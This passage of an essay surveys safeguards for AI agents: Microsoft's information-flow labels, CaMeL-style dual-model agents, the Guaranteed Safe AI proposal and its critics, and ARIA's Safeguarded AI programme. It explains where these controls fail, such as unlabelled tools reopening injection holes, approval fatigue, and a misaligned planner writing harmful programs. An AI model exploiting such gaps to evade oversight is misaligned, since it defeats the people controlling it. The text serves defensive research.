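The labels can also prevent honest mistakes. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, which Marco may not see yet, and Marco has also written. The agent reads both emails before it drafts a reply to Marco. Only people who could read both may receive that reply:

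{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the result, so the agent can't send him the reply on its own. If Priya had copied him on her email, the agent could.

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, has a similar feature behind an experimental switch, but it doesn't cover all of the assistant's tools. GitHub's connector for agents can label public material as untrusted. Sequrity AI, a smaller company where one of the multi-CaMeL researchers works, compares ordinary and CaMeL-style agents in its product documentation, *Single-LLM vs. Dual-LLM Agents*. These are early products, and the Microsoft and GitHub features protect only developers or users who turn them on.

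Microsoft acknowledges that FIDES has weaknesses. The most serious is probably that it treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, so one forgotten label can restore the vulnerability it is meant to remove. A checklist would be useful here, because an auditor with a list of the agent's tools could check that each one is labelled.

The labels can also be too strict. After an agent reads one untrusted bug report, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless somebody removes the report, so the software may block legitimate work. Developers can have the software ask a person instead of refusing, but then safety again depends on that person's attention, and Microsoft warns that constant approval requests make people less vigilant.

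### What "guaranteed safe AI" would require

CaMeL's guarantee covers only an agent's tool calls. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed guarantees about what an AI system does to the outside world. They argued that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system, partly because conditions change after release. Their alternative has three parts. For an AI that schedules power stations, they might look like this:

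- The **world model** describes mathematically how the grid would respond to a schedule, including a range of possible demand and equipment faults.
- The **safety specification** says which effects are acceptable, such as no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout in the next hour.
- The **verifier** checks the proposed schedule against both and produces a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

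The operators would use the schedule only if it passed. They wouldn't need to understand how the AI had produced it.

Each part can be more or less rigorous, and the researchers ranked the options:

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, only assumptions buried in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
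| Safety specification | None | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No numerical guarantee | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Most red-teaming belongs near the bottom of the verifier scale. For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier that can at least measure how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

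The result also depends on the world model being right. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 99% for ten steps but only 37% for 1,000.

One answer is to look only a few steps ahead and keep a simple backup controller ready. The verifier then has to check only that the backup could still bring the system to safety if it took over now, rather than prove that the advanced AI will behave well forever.

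### Can anyone specify the world, or harm?

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which ruled out certain bugs. But Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. The proof did not cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself.

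Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Advocates of provable safety had suggested machines that could make DNA but provably could not make dangerous pathogens. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects exactly would require simulating the whole human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

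In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the more general criticism that proving an AI safe relative to a world model moves the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend that time working directly on the threat model. He also considers even an AI model with only a few billion weights far too large for today's verification tools.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, answers these objections by arguing that the world model has to be cautious but not exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. For viruses, a checker could test whether any of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, and reject the sequence if so. This would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't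 require simulating a human body.

This is a good answer to the claim that the model must be perfect, but it is less convincing for DNA. The checker would still need reliable predictions of how proteins interact, and the full scheme is beyond current capabilities, according to the reply. The checker would also miss harm by other routes, such as a person using gene-editing tools to insert a sequence directly into human cells.

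"Harm" is even harder to define than infection. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Developers could use a rule that is easier to check, such as a list of banned topics, but a capable system might follow it and still do harm.

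The reply recommends narrow specifications for particular uses, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It accepts that chatbots are a poor fit because natural language is too open-ended. This is a large concession, since conversation is one of the main uses of AI. The remaining disagreement is about how much danger the narrow specifications would remove. Secure power and water systems would give a hostile AI, or a person using one, fewer ways to cause a disaster without making the AI itself less hostile.

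### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple led the programme until he became its technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it has a budget of £59 million. It started in mid-2024 with a plan to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI's decisions in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped to build support for requiring powerful AI to operate only behind such a gatekeeper.

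ARIA has changed the plan a lot. In November 2025, its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* explained that leading models had improved faster than expected. ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper because it expected ordinary models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. It moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. Later it dropped a planned funding round for physical systems but let existing projects finish, including one that models supply chains for medicines.

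In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, the current director, Ammann, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and will end in late 2027. ARIA invites teams to build important security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each system. One early idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. Paying people to attack verified software is sensible because they may find that a proof relies on an assumption that is false in practice.

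ARIA cites the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks as its reasons for the change, not the critics' objections. Still, the programme has moved towards software, where those objections are weakest. Software already consists of symbols, so it needs a much simpler world model than a hospital or a power grid.

### What cheaper proofs leave unsolved

Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with the proofs, and AI agents have since written millions of lines of machine-checked proof about real software. But he thought many of the greatest difficulties came earlier, in modelling and specification, and making proofs easier to write does not remove those difficulties. He predicted that AI would not help enough with them until it was too late.

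CaMeL's interpreter and policies are ordinary programs, so engineers could try to prove that the agent in the Bob example never sends a document to anyone outside that document's list of permitted readers. With AI, that proof would take much less work. But if the company lists every employee as a permitted reader of every document, the agent could still send the payroll to a temporary worker without violating the property that was proved.

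Ammann's programme therefore also funds tools that help people find counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification. Which risks are acceptable can't be settled by proof, and the programme supports other researchers who are studying how the people affected by a system could help decide.

Choosing the right document for Bob depends on what Bob meant. The quarantined model may misread accurate notes or rely on false ones without breaking any policy. Engineers can limit the consequences of these mistakes, but they have no general way to prove that the model won't make them.

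An agent has to call a tool to leak a file, and the software can refuse the call. A chatbot may have no separate action to block. If it explains how to make a weapon, the answer itself does the harm, and blocking all answers would make the chatbot useless. A filter can look for dangerous answers, but safety then depends on the filter identifying them correctly.

Agents have a similar weakness if the model itself has harmful aims. CaMeL keeps outside text away from the planner, but a misaligned planner could write a harmful program without an attacker's help. The policies would still apply to every tool call and might block some of the damage. A company could reasonably promise that its agent cannot email customer records to outsiders, and hire an auditor to try to make it do so, but it has no comparable way to guarantee that the agent will use those records wisely.
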